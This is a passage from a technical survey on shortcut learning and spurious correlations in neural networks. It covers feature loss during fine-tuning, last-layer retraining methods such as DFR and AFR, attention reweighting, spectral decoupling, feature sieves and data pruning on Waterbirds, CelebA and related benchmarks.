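Later work has found both features that are lost and features that survive without reaching the output. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) compared BERT before and after fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. General language features stayed mostly unchanged in the third layer, but task-specific ones began to replace them around the sixth, and they had largely disappeared by the twelfth and last. This fits the drops in compression, which came from probes on BERT's final output. A feature missing from the penultimate representation may therefore still exist in earlier layers.

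*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) found much better preservation. After the experimenters trained every parameter of a pretrained network on seven further tasks, a linear probe scored 77.2 on the earlier tasks, compared with 75.4 on a copy frozen after the first task and 72.0 on the pretrained network. Even without DeltaHippo, the paper's method for preventing forgetting, the classes remained largely separable, but the network's output layer could no longer use this separation well. Correcting the activations along a few directions restored access. Because the experimenters fitted that correction with labels from the earlier tasks, the result shows that the information survived but doesn't show that the network could have recovered it unaided.

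Less direct evidence comes from changes to the weights. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, split the change that fine-tuning made to a language model's weights into components ordered by size. When they kept only the largest components, the accuracy gap between groups on CivilComments shrank by up to a factor of five, while accuracy fell by less than two points. Keeping the smallest components or a random selection did not have the same effect. Since they fitted nothing new, the fine-tuned model must already have contained the information needed to classify the affected comments better. However, they tested the model's outputs, not its representations, and describe the evidence as preliminary.

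The duration of fine-tuning may explain some of the disagreement. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several equivalent expansions. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of the expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions, which had made up half of their output. But when the input contained an omitted expansion, the models still represented it almost exactly like its retained equivalents, and kept doing so for orders of magnitude more training steps. The representations then drifted apart, and the models' predictions from such inputs got worse.

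Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to noise in the weight updates. They used the Adam optimizer, whose steps have a size of roughly the learning rate η:

1. If successive steps point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η.
2. If the steps point in random directions, the distance grows only as η√*t*, and the time is proportional to 1/η².

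Tripling the learning rate η should make a directed change three times as fast and a random drift nine times as fast. Across three learning rates, the time it took for the output to change scaled as 1/η, and the time it took for representations to be lost scaled as 1/η². Weight decay could make representations disappear sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented their loss.

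In a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone, French output disappeared well before 100 steps, and the representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. When French text returned to the training data before this deterioration began, the model recovered French almost at once, but afterwards it relearned the language much more slowly. Tests on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code-writing model, showed a similar separation between the loss of output and the loss of representations only in some cases.

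These experiments show that a pretrained feature can persist long after the network stops using it, even without any gradient to maintain it. The bird features in networks trained on Waterbirds may have persisted in the same way. However, none of the experiments tested a hard feature in competition with an easy one. Fine-tuning made the deleted expansions and the French text unnecessary, but did not introduce a shortcut in their place.

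## What retraining the output layer repairs

If a network makes little use of a feature that its representation encodes well, training a new output layer should be enough to fix this. But its training examples have to include enough cases in which the easy feature predicts the wrong label. Otherwise, the new layer is as likely to rely on the easy feature as the old one was.

The balanced sets that Kirichenko and colleagues use for Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) require group labels and are often small. Half of the CelebA validation set contains about 90 blond men, so a balanced set drawn from it has fewer than 400 images.

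### Why held-out examples work better

Training images are less useful for this purpose because the network may have memorized the minority images among them. Suppose the two-entry example has a third entry that stores what the network memorized. It is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds in the minority groups of the training set, and 0 for every other image. With the weights (1, 0, 2), a training image of a waterbird on land scores

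1 × (−1) + 0 × (+1) + 2 × (+1) = +1,

which is right. These weights classify every training image correctly without using the hard entry, even if the groups are balanced. But a new waterbird on land has 0 in the third entry, so it scores −1 and the network gets it wrong. When an experimenter fits the layer to held-out images, the third entry is always 0, and only the hard entry can classify the minority groups.

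*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) compares retraining the last layer on data already used to train the extractor with retraining it on part of the training data set aside beforehand. Both times the retraining was class-balanced, which leaves the groups within a class imbalanced. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Class-balanced ERM | New output layer, reused training data | New output layer, held-out data |
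|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 71.0% | 77.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 61.9% | 77.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 67.0% | 63.0% |

Retraining the output layer on the original training data changed accuracy by less than two points on every dataset. Retraining it on held-out data raised accuracy by 5 to 18 points on three datasets but lowered it on MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the MultiNLI feature extractor needed the held-out examples for its own training. The held-out figures are the best of four splits, so they may be slightly too high.

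Retraining the output layer on data the network has already seen can still help if the groups are balanced, as in the earlier Waterbirds comparison. Memorization of that data evidently hides only some of the information the output layer needs.

### Retraining without group labels

The gains in the table were surprising because the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training data. LaBonte and colleagues called the gains a "free lunch" because they required no extra data or group labels. In a second comparison, they used half of each validation set and varied how they balanced it.

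| Dataset | No balancing | Balanced classes | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes worked as well as balancing the groups on Waterbirds and nearly as well on CivilComments. Waterbirds is a special case because the background doesn't predict the bird in its validation set. Group labels still made a clear difference on CelebA and MultiNLI.

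Retraining the output layer can help substantially even with few examples from the worst group. For CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues started with 92 images from each group, then replaced three quarters of the blond men, the worst group, with blond women, leaving 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Averaged over the four datasets, retraining with a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the total gain over ordinary ERM. That figure includes the benefit of balancing the classes.

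*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR) looks for the minority examples without group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the network by ERM on 80% of the training data and refit the output layer on the other 20%. They give each held-out example *i* the weight

μᵢ = βᵢ exp(−γ*p*ᵢ) / Σⱼ βⱼ exp(−γ*p*ⱼ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct label, and βᵢ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The setting γ controls how strongly the weights favour examples that the network gets wrong. At γ = 0, only the class matters. At γ = 4.4, an example with a probability of 0.1 counts about 50 times as much as one from the same class with a probability of 0.99.

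The new output weights *w* then minimize

Σᵢ μᵢ ℓᵢ(*w*) + λ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* and *w*₀ contains the original output weights. The second term limits how far the layer can move from its starting point.

This weighting depends on held-out data. A network that has memorized its training set gives nearly every training label a probability close to 1, so the weights within a class would be almost equal. On held-out Waterbirds images, the network does much worse on the minority groups, so they receive 46% of the total weight at γ = 4.4, even though they make up only about 5% of the training distribution.

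AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds and 73.4% on MultiNLI, compared with 92.9% and 74.7% for DFR. On CelebA it reached only 82.0%, compared with 88.3% for DFR. The network often misclassifies blond women as well as blond men in CelebA, and the women outnumber the men by about 14 to one, so they receive most of the extra weight. With group-balanced weights on the same held-out images, worst-group accuracy rose as high as 86%.

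Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues also trained a small network to find better weights from the ERM predictions and class labels. It could not balance the CelebA groups either, which suggests that those predictions don't contain enough information to separate the groups.

LaBonte and colleagues looked for useful examples another way, by comparing the final network with a copy from earlier in training. They requested labels only for the held-out examples on which the two disagreed most, then fine-tuned the output layer on those examples. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 83.9% with less than 3% of the held-out class labels. Both this method and AFR still used some group labels to choose their settings.

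### Why imbalanced held-out data seemed to help

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first considered *neural collapse* as an explanation for the free lunch. Neural collapse is the tendency of a network, late in training, to give all training images of a class nearly the same representation. That shared representation is close to the class average, which for waterbirds mostly reflects birds on water. An output layer that separates the class averages could therefore rely heavily on the background.

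Held-out images do not collapse in the same way, so an output layer fitted to them might avoid this bias. Gradient descent would move that layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, which earlier theory links to the best worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

Hill and colleagues measured collapse with

NC₁ = (1/*K*) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where *K* is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class averages, and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance of those averages. The measure approaches 0 as the features collapse. It fell in the first few passes through the data but then stayed roughly constant. Even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, it had not approached 0 on any of the four datasets.

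Their measurements may not show what happens in the penultimate layer. The ResNet-50 features had 100,352 entries, which matches the network's 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions before it averages each map over its positions. Averaging removes differences between positions, so the output layer could read a more collapsed representation than those maps.

The rest of the hypothesis failed too. If a large margin explained the gains, groups with a larger minimum margin on the held-out data should have had higher test accuracy. The correlations between minimum margin and test accuracy were only weak to moderate, from −0.14 to 0.53. The new output layer also had not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

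Hill and colleagues then tested whether group balance was responsible. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the classes balanced and the size of each set fixed. They compared retraining the output layer to training with ERM on the two sets combined, so both methods had the same amount of data.

Retraining the output layer helped substantially only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set, and it hurt performance when the held-out ratio was lower. On CivilComments, a network whose output layer was retrained at a given ratio did about as well as one trained entirely at that ratio.

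The worst-group accuracies of the retrained and ERM networks were also strongly correlated on some datasets. Depending on the held-out ratio, the correlation coefficient was 0.995 to 0.999 on CivilComments, 0.90 to 0.96 on Waterbirds, 0.74 to 0.87 on MultiNLI, and 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. The direct comparisons of ratios are better evidence, because a correlation shows only that the two accuracies rise and fall together.

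The finding also held with the usual group proportions. On all four datasets, retraining without any balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's. Tests with a small Swin Transformer gave similar results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Hill and colleagues conclude that class-balanced retraining and AFR work mainly by making the groups more balanced. They attribute much of the earlier gain on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes during ERM by sampling the rarer class more often, which can lower worst-group accuracy as training continues. Retraining a linear layer on fixed features avoids this problem.

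Hill and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds gain to the better-balanced validation set. The balance accounts for the 92.6% in the second table but not for the rise from 72.6% to 77.4% in the first, where the held-out images came from the training set. Chance may explain some of that rise, because the ERM figure had a standard deviation of 3.2 points and the retraining figure was the best of four. On CelebA and CivilComments, a few of Hill and colleagues' own combinations also beat every class-balanced ERM network by at least one standard deviation, so group balance may not explain every gain.

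### Reading a gain as evidence of neglect

A gain from retraining still shows that the representation contains usable information. It doesn't show that ERM fitted the original output layer badly, because a new layer trained on data with the same group balance as the original training set generally does little or no better, as the ten-class Dominoes experiment also suggested. The network's neglect of harder features seems to come from the training data and the representation together.

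For the same reason, if retraining the output layer on imbalanced held-out data doesn't improve performance, that is not evidence that a feature is missing, because the new layer may have learned the same shortcut.

A gain can also come from changing the constant *b* without changing the weight on the core feature. CelebA has 5.7 times as many non-blond training images as blond ones. If the output layer estimates probabilities well, balancing the classes should add about log 5.7 = 1.74 to every blond score. A blond man whose score was −1 would then score 0.74, and the network would label him correctly without giving hair any more weight relative to gender.

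The change in the constant could account for a large part of some gains. On CelebA, balancing the classes accounted for 32 of the 45 points between unbalanced retraining and DFR in the second table. On CivilComments, it accounted for 23 of 24. Class balancing may also have changed the feature weights, so these figures are at best an upper bound on the effect of the constant. The classes in MultiNLI were already balanced, so the 6 points that group balancing added there are better evidence of neglect.

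### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. There were coloured patches on the skin in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto half of the malignant validation and test images. The validation set had 60 images in each group.

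| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, and that group's accuracy rose by 21 points after retraining. But accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell by almost 17 points, making them the new worst group. The lowest accuracy of any group therefore rose by 13 points.

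Le and colleagues also examined the output weights. DFR set 96% of them to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. They take this as a sign that most of the features were irrelevant, but DFR's L1 penalty can also zero the weight on a useful feature if another carries similar information. The penalty may have had to be strong because there were only 240 balanced images.

Class activation maps showed which parts of each image contributed to the network's output. Each map is computed by multiplying every unit's response at each image position by that unit's output weight, then adding the results across units. After retraining, the maps showed more activity on the lesion, but in some images the patch remained active. Some units responded only to lesions, and others only to patches or other irrelevant areas. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch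 when there was one. DFR kept some of these mixed units.

Le and colleagues conclude that DFR is still susceptible to spurious correlations, but they warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not apply to other datasets. Their examples show that mixed units exist, but they don't show how much those units affect predictions.

The accuracies do not clearly show that patches caused the original errors. If the ERM model had relied heavily on patches as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting one onto malignant images should have lowered its accuracy, but accuracy on those images was about 65% with or without the patch. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, so a general bias toward predicting "benign" could explain much of the error. Balanced retraining would then make the model predict "malignant" more often, which fits the rise in accuracy on malignant lesions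 and the fall on benign lesions without patches.

After DFR, the network classified images with patches more accurately than images without them, in both classes. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since in the balanced set every malignant image with a patch had a pasted one. If so, the balanced set introduced a new shortcut, although it was meant to remove the original one.

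### Features mixed by pooling

Mixed units could also arise in the last step before the output layer. A convolutional network first produces feature maps, each of which records one unit's response at many positions. *Global average pooling* then replaces each map with its average:

*h*ⱼ = (1/*P*) Σₚ *A*ⱼₚ,

where *A*ⱼₚ is the response of map *j* at position *p*, and *P* is the number of positions. A map may respond to the digit in the top half of a Dominoes image and to the photograph in the bottom half. The average combines the two responses, and the output layer can't tell which position each came from.

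Chew and Wang (2026) argue in *Deep Attention Reweighting* that this mixing limits DFR. Their method, DAR, replaces the equal weights 1/*P* with weights *a*ⱼₚ that an attention module computes for each image. The module can give more weight to positions in the photograph and less to those in the digit before combining the responses. Chew and Wang freeze the convolutional layers and train the attention module and output layer on 1,000 balanced images.

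To measure the mixing, they replaced one half of a Dominoes image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the activations or outputs changed. If *E*_core and *E*_spu are the changes from replacing the photograph and the digit, the core effect percentage is the average of

100 × *E*_core / (*E*_core + *E*_spu).

Whole feature maps often scored about 50%, but individual positions scored close to 0% or 100%, so the two signals were mostly separate until pooling combined them. The network's final outputs scored 69.9% after ERM, 81.6% after DFR and 95.2% after DAR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained without the correlation.

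A linear layer can sometimes separate signals that are mixed within individual entries. Suppose one entry equals *e* + *c* and another equals *e* − *c*, where *e* is the easy signal and *c* the core signal. Both entries would score 50%, but half their difference is *c*, so a new output layer could separate the signals perfectly. If the entries are instead *e* + *c* and *e* + 0.8*c*, recovering *c* takes weights of 5 and −5, which amplify independent noise about sevenfold. The difficulty depends on how similar the mixtures are, which the score for individual entries doesn't measure.

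DAR has a modest advantage in accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on minority groups, not worst-group accuracy, for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious (dog breeds and backgrounds) | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals (animals and backgrounds) | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
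| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars (cars, backgrounds and nearby objects) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DAR beat DFR by 1.2 to 4.0 points. On CelebA, the 1.2-point difference is about as large as DFR's standard deviation across three runs.

DAR also trains more parameters than DFR, which alone could explain the gain. To test this, Chew and Wang retrained both the last convolutional layer and the output layer, which together have more parameters than DAR trains. On Spuco-Animals, this did only slightly better than DFR and worse than DAR. On Dominoes, the core effect percentage rose to 85.7% with this method and to 83.0% with a second fully connected layer added after pooling. Extra parameters alone were therefore not enough to produce the gain, although the larger retrained layer may also have overfitted the 1,000 images.

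A test on coloured digits supports the explanation more directly. Colour and shape occupy the same positions in these images, so attention to position should not help separate them, and DAR did about as well as DFR.

### Three reasons for a shortfall

A new output layer may misclassify many minority examples because it was trained on too few balanced examples to find the core feature. A linear layer with 2,048 inputs can fit any labels for up to 2,049 images, unless their representations line up in an unusual way. So it can fit the 368 balanced CelebA images perfectly without finding a rule that works on new ones. With only five group-labelled Waterbirds images, DFR did worse than ERM. AFR used those five images only to choose its settings and came close to its best result, but it also had the class labels for its whole held-out set.

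Adding balanced examples is a simple way to test whether a shortage of them is limiting worst-group accuracy. If that accuracy keeps rising, the shortage was at least partly responsible. Resampling the same minority images more often is a weaker test because it adds no new information about the core feature.

If accuracy levels off, the core feature may be entangled with the spurious one. An experimenter can train a readout on the feature maps from before pooling, using the same frozen extractor and balanced images. An improvement like the one from DAR suggests that the network computed a usable core feature but pooling made it harder to read. This test can miss features that overlap in position, as colour and shape do in a coloured digit.

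If neither step helps, the extractor may lack the feature. Comparing it with a network trained without the spurious correlation, as on ColorMNIST, can help show whether the examples are just too hard.

LaBonte and colleagues found another possible sign of missing features when they fine-tuned the output layer using only held-out examples that the ERM network had misclassified. Accuracy on those examples remained very low, falling to 0% in some cases on MultiNLI. They infer that the layer could not learn these examples without changes to the features, though wrong labels or too little fine-tuning could also explain the low accuracy.

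## What to do when the representation lacks the feature

When a new output layer fitted on plenty of balanced images still does badly on the minority groups, but a network trained without the shortcut does well on them, the extractor has to change. Most papers that propose ways to change it report test accuracy, which can also rise because training found better output weights. Group DRO's 22-point lead over ERM on Waterbirds, for example, disappeared once both networks had new output layers.

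A fairer way to compare the ERM extractor with the new one is to train the same kind of output layer on each, using the same balanced images. If the new extractor scores higher, its representation makes the core feature easier to use.

### Changing the loss or the learning rate

*Spectral decoupling* is the remedy for gradient starvation that *Gradient Starvation* proposes. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the scores *s*ᵢ themselves:

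Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ².

The loss on a correctly classified image keeps falling as its score grows, but adding this penalty makes the total lowest at a moderate score. At λ = 0.1, that score is about 1.6, and the wrong label still has a probability of 16%.

The earlier toy example with *d* copies of the easy feature shows how this can help. Let *A* be the total weight on the copies and *w* the weight on the hard feature, so that the score is

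*A*(*y* + *n*₁) + *w*(*y* + *n*₂).

The new loss depends on the weights only through the score. Because *n*₁ and *n*₂ have the same distribution, swapping *A* and *w* doesn't change the average loss. The loss is also strictly convex, so its minimum is at *A* = *w*, however many copies there are. A faint feature benefits in the same way, since the loss no longer penalizes a large weight on it. But the features only tie, as they do with the feature reconstruction regularizer.

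On the version of Coloured MNIST with 25% wrong labels, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network had still learned colour. It scored 9.4% on blank images that kept only the misleading colour, the same as the ERM network. But it was less confident than the ERM network on these images, so when a digit was present, its shape could often override the colour.

This result is evidence about the network's outputs. It doesn't show how much of the 45-point gain required a different extractor, because the experimenters did not fit a new output layer to the ERM network. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, but Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) reached 88.3% with an ordinary ERM extractor. The CelebA version also pulls each class's scores towards a separate target, which could shift the balance between the classes much as class-balanced retraining does.

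The main weakness is that the experimenters used the test environment to choose the settings. Where colour and shape conflict in the Coloured MNIST training images, colour matches the label about 65% of the time, so the best score for such an image favours the class indicated by colour, with or without the penalty. With the chosen settings, the network did well on the test images by fitting the training images less closely. Its training accuracy was only 70.0%, although colour alone gives about 85%. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) also describes tuning the version with class targets directly on test data in one experiment.

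Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, found spectral decoupling much less effective on the same task. It reached 49.8% from random weights and 65.5% after a period of ERM training. They also applied six methods, including spectral decoupling, to a network that already relied only on shape. Even with the strongest penalties they considered, training moved the network back towards relying on colour.

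Raising the learning rate is a simpler change. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that in artificial and natural image datasets, larger rates improved accuracy on data without the shortcut. They attribute this partly to the network making confident mistakes on the training examples that break the correlation.

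Confident mistakes could matter because of how the logistic loss weights examples. If a network gives every example a score of size *s*, a wrongly classified example pushes on the weights *e*^*s* times as hard as a correctly classified one. In two of the datasets, 2.5% of the training examples broke the correlation. If the network misclassifies only those examples, they supply half of the total push when *s* is about 3.7, where *e*^*s* is 39.

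Barsbey and colleagues also compared each penultimate-layer unit's average activation for its preferred class with its average for the other classes, on images where the shortcut did not predict the label. Larger learning rates made units more selective for the core feature. This is better evidence about the representation than accuracy is, but it does not test whether the feature can be decoded. A feature spread over many units can be easy to decode even if no single unit is selective for it.

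The proposed mechanism depends on exceptions in the training data, so it doesn't help when the correlation is perfect. Large steps may also harm a pretrained network. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, unused representations decayed faster at higher learning rates.

### Forcing the network to learn a second feature

If the shortcut fits every training label, the training set can't show which of two rules is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) addresses this case by training two output heads to fit the training labels but disagree on unlabelled images from the conditions in which the network will work. It then uses a few new labels to choose between the heads. Suppose one head follows the background, the other follows the bird, and the two point to different labels in half of the unlabelled photographs. The heads then disagree on that half, and a label for any one of those photographs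 identifies the better head.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) applies a similar idea to an ensemble of models, and warns that poorly chosen extra images can introduce another shortcut. If the extra images are all darker than the training set, a second model could classify bright images by their background and reverse that rule for dark ones. It would disagree with the first model as required without learning anything about birds.

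*Diversify and Disambiguate* mainly tests its method by measuring worst-group accuracy on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in which the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label. Pretrained networks often contain the core feature already, so the two heads might differ only in how they weight existing features. High accuracy would therefore not show that the extractor had learned a new feature.

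Zhang and colleagues build a varied representation first and leave the choice between its features for later:

1. Train a network and stop before it overfits.
2. Split the training data into the examples it classified correctly and those it got wrong.
3. Train another network from random weights to minimize the loss on whichever of these groups has the higher loss.
4. Split the data again by the new network's mistakes, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
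5. Train a single extractor with one linear head per network, so that each head reproduces the predictions of its network.

On Coloured MNIST, a first network that follows colour gets everything in one group right and everything in the other wrong. A network that follows shape is right on about 75% of each group, so its loss in the worse group is much lower, and the second round therefore favours shape.

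The table gives test accuracy for three methods for training a network to ignore colour. IRM and vREx compare training sets in which colour predicts the label to different degrees. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues froze the rich representation and trained only the classifier.

| Method | Random weights | After ERM training | Rich representation | Frozen rich representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
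| IRM | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| vREx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8% | 65.5% | 69.8% | 70.4% |

A network trained on shape alone scored 72.1%, so the frozen representation made nearly all of the shape information usable. This is close to a decoding test, but it doesn't include a frozen ERM representation for comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues recovered digits well from ERM networks on a similar dataset, so ordinary training may have produced much of the same information.

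The procedure also depends on the first network making mistakes, because those mistakes form the second group. With a perfect shortcut the network makes none, so the second group is empty. Zhang and colleagues treat this case as already solved, because the first feature then works in all the training environments. In the 100% version of Dominoes, however, that feature is the digit, which is the shortcut.

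They avoid an assumption common in related methods, that the second-easiest feature is the right one. To show that this assumption can fail, they made a version of Coloured MNIST in which shape predicted the training labels better than colour did. Methods that looked for the second-easiest feature failed on it.

The *feature sieve* works inside a single network. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and train it to predict the label. Training it doesn't change the main network, so it can use only features that are already there. At regular intervals, they freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the layers below it so that it gives every class the same probability. This makes the features it was using harder to extract, and the later layers have to use others. Which features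 count as easy depends on where the auxiliary network is attached and how large it is.

Tiwari and Shenoy decoded both features, layer by layer, on the original version of Dominoes. In the ERM network, the vehicle was partly decodable in the early layers but less so in the later ones. The sieve made the digit less decodable and the vehicle more decodable in the higher layers. The method therefore changed the representation, in the direction the suppression view predicts.

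The improvement in classification was small. With the digits randomized, accuracy rose from 58.1% under ERM to 62.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. With the vehicles randomized, the sieve network scored 48.9%, so it had stopped using the digits but had learned little about the vehicles. Shah and colleagues had shown that the vehicles are not too hard to learn. The sieve worked far better with coloured zeros and ones, where accuracy with random colours rose from 57.0% to 99.5%.

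The sieve also needs validation data that favour the right feature. When Tiwari and Shenoy chose its settings using validation images with random digit shapes, it kept colour and ignored shape. They also tested it on BAR, a set of action photographs in which backgrounds correlate with actions, such as rocks with climbing. Even when the validation images had the same correlation as the training set, accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds still rose from 35.3% to 65.8%. Self-supervised learning followed by ERM, without a sieve, reached 60.9%, so better starting features could explain much of the improvement over ERM alone on BAR.

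### Protecting features from pretraining

If pretraining has already supplied the core feature, it may be enough to stop later training from damaging it. Ye and colleagues designed *Freeze then Train* for noisy core features, which ERM tends to neglect in favour of cleaner spurious ones. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training images through a pretrained extractor and find the directions in which the representations vary most, without using the labels.
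2. Freeze a copy of the extractor that outputs these directions. They make up a share *p* of the final representation.
3. Train a second copy by ERM, together with the output layer, to supply the remaining entries.
4. Refit the output layer on balanced images.

Ye and colleagues prove that in their linear model the error approaches its minimum if the frozen part is large enough to include the core signal. The table gives their results on Waterbirds, where "worst group" means the worse of the two backgrounds in these results. All the figures come from refitted output layers, so you can use them to compare the representations directly.

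| Wrong bird labels | ERM (*p* = 0) | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.5 | Frozen features only (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

With 10% wrong labels, freezing a quarter of the representation recovered 4.8 points. Freezing all of it did slightly better, so the benefit came from keeping ImageNet features that ERM would have spoiled. With clean labels, Freeze then Train was no better than ERM.

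The method can't protect a feature that the network didn't learn in pretraining. Its first step keeps the directions with the most variance, so it could also miss a feature that is present but accounts for little variance, such as the parity in Lampinen and colleagues' two-output network.

Another approach is to fit a linear output layer to the frozen pretrained network, then fine-tune all the weights. Because the fitted layer already classifies most training images correctly, fine-tuning tends to change the pretrained features less. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested this on ten-class Dominoes with a pretrained ResNet-50. Their test images paired photographs from a different collection with random digits.

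| Training | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from random weights | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning the pretrained network | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| Linear layer only | 79.1% | 77.0% |
| Linear layer, then fine-tuning | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| Average of sparse linear layers, then fine-tuning | 86.7% | 82.4% |

Fitting the output layer first made a 48.5-point difference in accuracy at 100% correlation. Fine-tuning after that still lowered accuracy slightly at 100%, but raised it by 5 points at 95%, where training on some of the images could improve the network's use of the photographs.

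The last row shows the best of three modifications, in which Trivedi and colleagues trained several sparse linear layers and averaged their weights so that the starting point would not depend on a single set of simple features. The other two modifications shifted the representations during training, either to change the linear layer's predictions as much as possible or to make them as uncertain as possible. Both also beat the ordinary linear layer on these test images, but by a smaller margin.

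These accuracies are for complete networks, so the 27.0% after ordinary fine-tuning could mean either that the photograph features were gone or that the output layer relied on the digits. Fitting a new output layer on random digits would help distinguish the two. Gains on natural images were much smaller. On Living17, a set of animal photographs, the best modified version reached 82.7% on unfamiliar subtypes, compared with 82.6% for the unmodified one. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified similar photographs from other collections, the best version gained about 2 points.

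### Changing the training data

The most direct fix is to train on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The ColorMNIST results showed that this can improve the extractor as well as the output layer.

Rebalancing often means discarding data, though. A Waterbirds training set with equal groups and no repeated images has only 4 × 56 = 224 images. That may be enough for a pretrained network to learn which features to use, but it is probably not enough for a randomly initialized network to learn to recognize birds.

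Fazla and Hashemi choose a more informative subset without group labels. Common methods for pruning datasets score each image by its loss during training, and an image with an unusual background gets a high loss even if the bird is easy to recognize. The score therefore says more about the background than about the bird. They separate the two by training two models:

1. The first model learns the shortcut. After each pass through the data, an image with loss ℓ gets the weight exp(−ℓ / median loss), so the easiest images count most. An image at the median has a weight of 0.37, and one with four times the median loss has 0.02.
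2. The second model learns what the first one missed. During its training, they add the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to its scores. If the first model gives the right label a probability of 0.95, the second model initially has only 0.05 left to correct. If the first model gives it 0.05, there is 0.95 left to correct.

Fazla and Hashemi use the losses that each model accumulates over training to give every image two scores, one for the difficulty of its spurious feature and one for the difficulty of its core feature. They use both scores to select images with and without the correlation, then train an ordinary ERM network on the selected images.

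Pruning the Waterbirds training set to 10% of its size raised the network's worst-group accuracy by 11.33%, apparently meaning percentage points. The pruned set has about 480 images and can't have been fully balanced, since there are only 56 waterbirds on land. Because the gain is in accuracy, it may come from the output layer alone, as most of the benefit of better-balanced groups did on CivilComments in experiments by Hill and colleagues. Pruning also removes examples that a network might need to learn a harder feature, so it is riskier when the extractor lacks that feature.

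### An order of diagnosis

Retraining the extractor takes more compute than any other repair, and the tests that take less can show whether it is needed. The table gives invented scores for a pretrained bird classifier fine-tuned on photographs whose backgrounds correlate strongly with the label. All scores come from test images with groups of equal size, and chance is 50%.

| Step | Measurement | Score |
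|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network's accuracy when the background matches the bird | 97% |
| 1 | Network's accuracy on the worst group, where they conflict | 40% |
| 2 | Average accuracy of a linear probe for the bird, random weights | 56% |
| 2 | The same probe, pretrained network before fine-tuning | 85% |
| 2 | The same probe, fine-tuned network | 79% |
| 3 | Worst-group accuracy with a new output layer, 400 balanced images | 70% |
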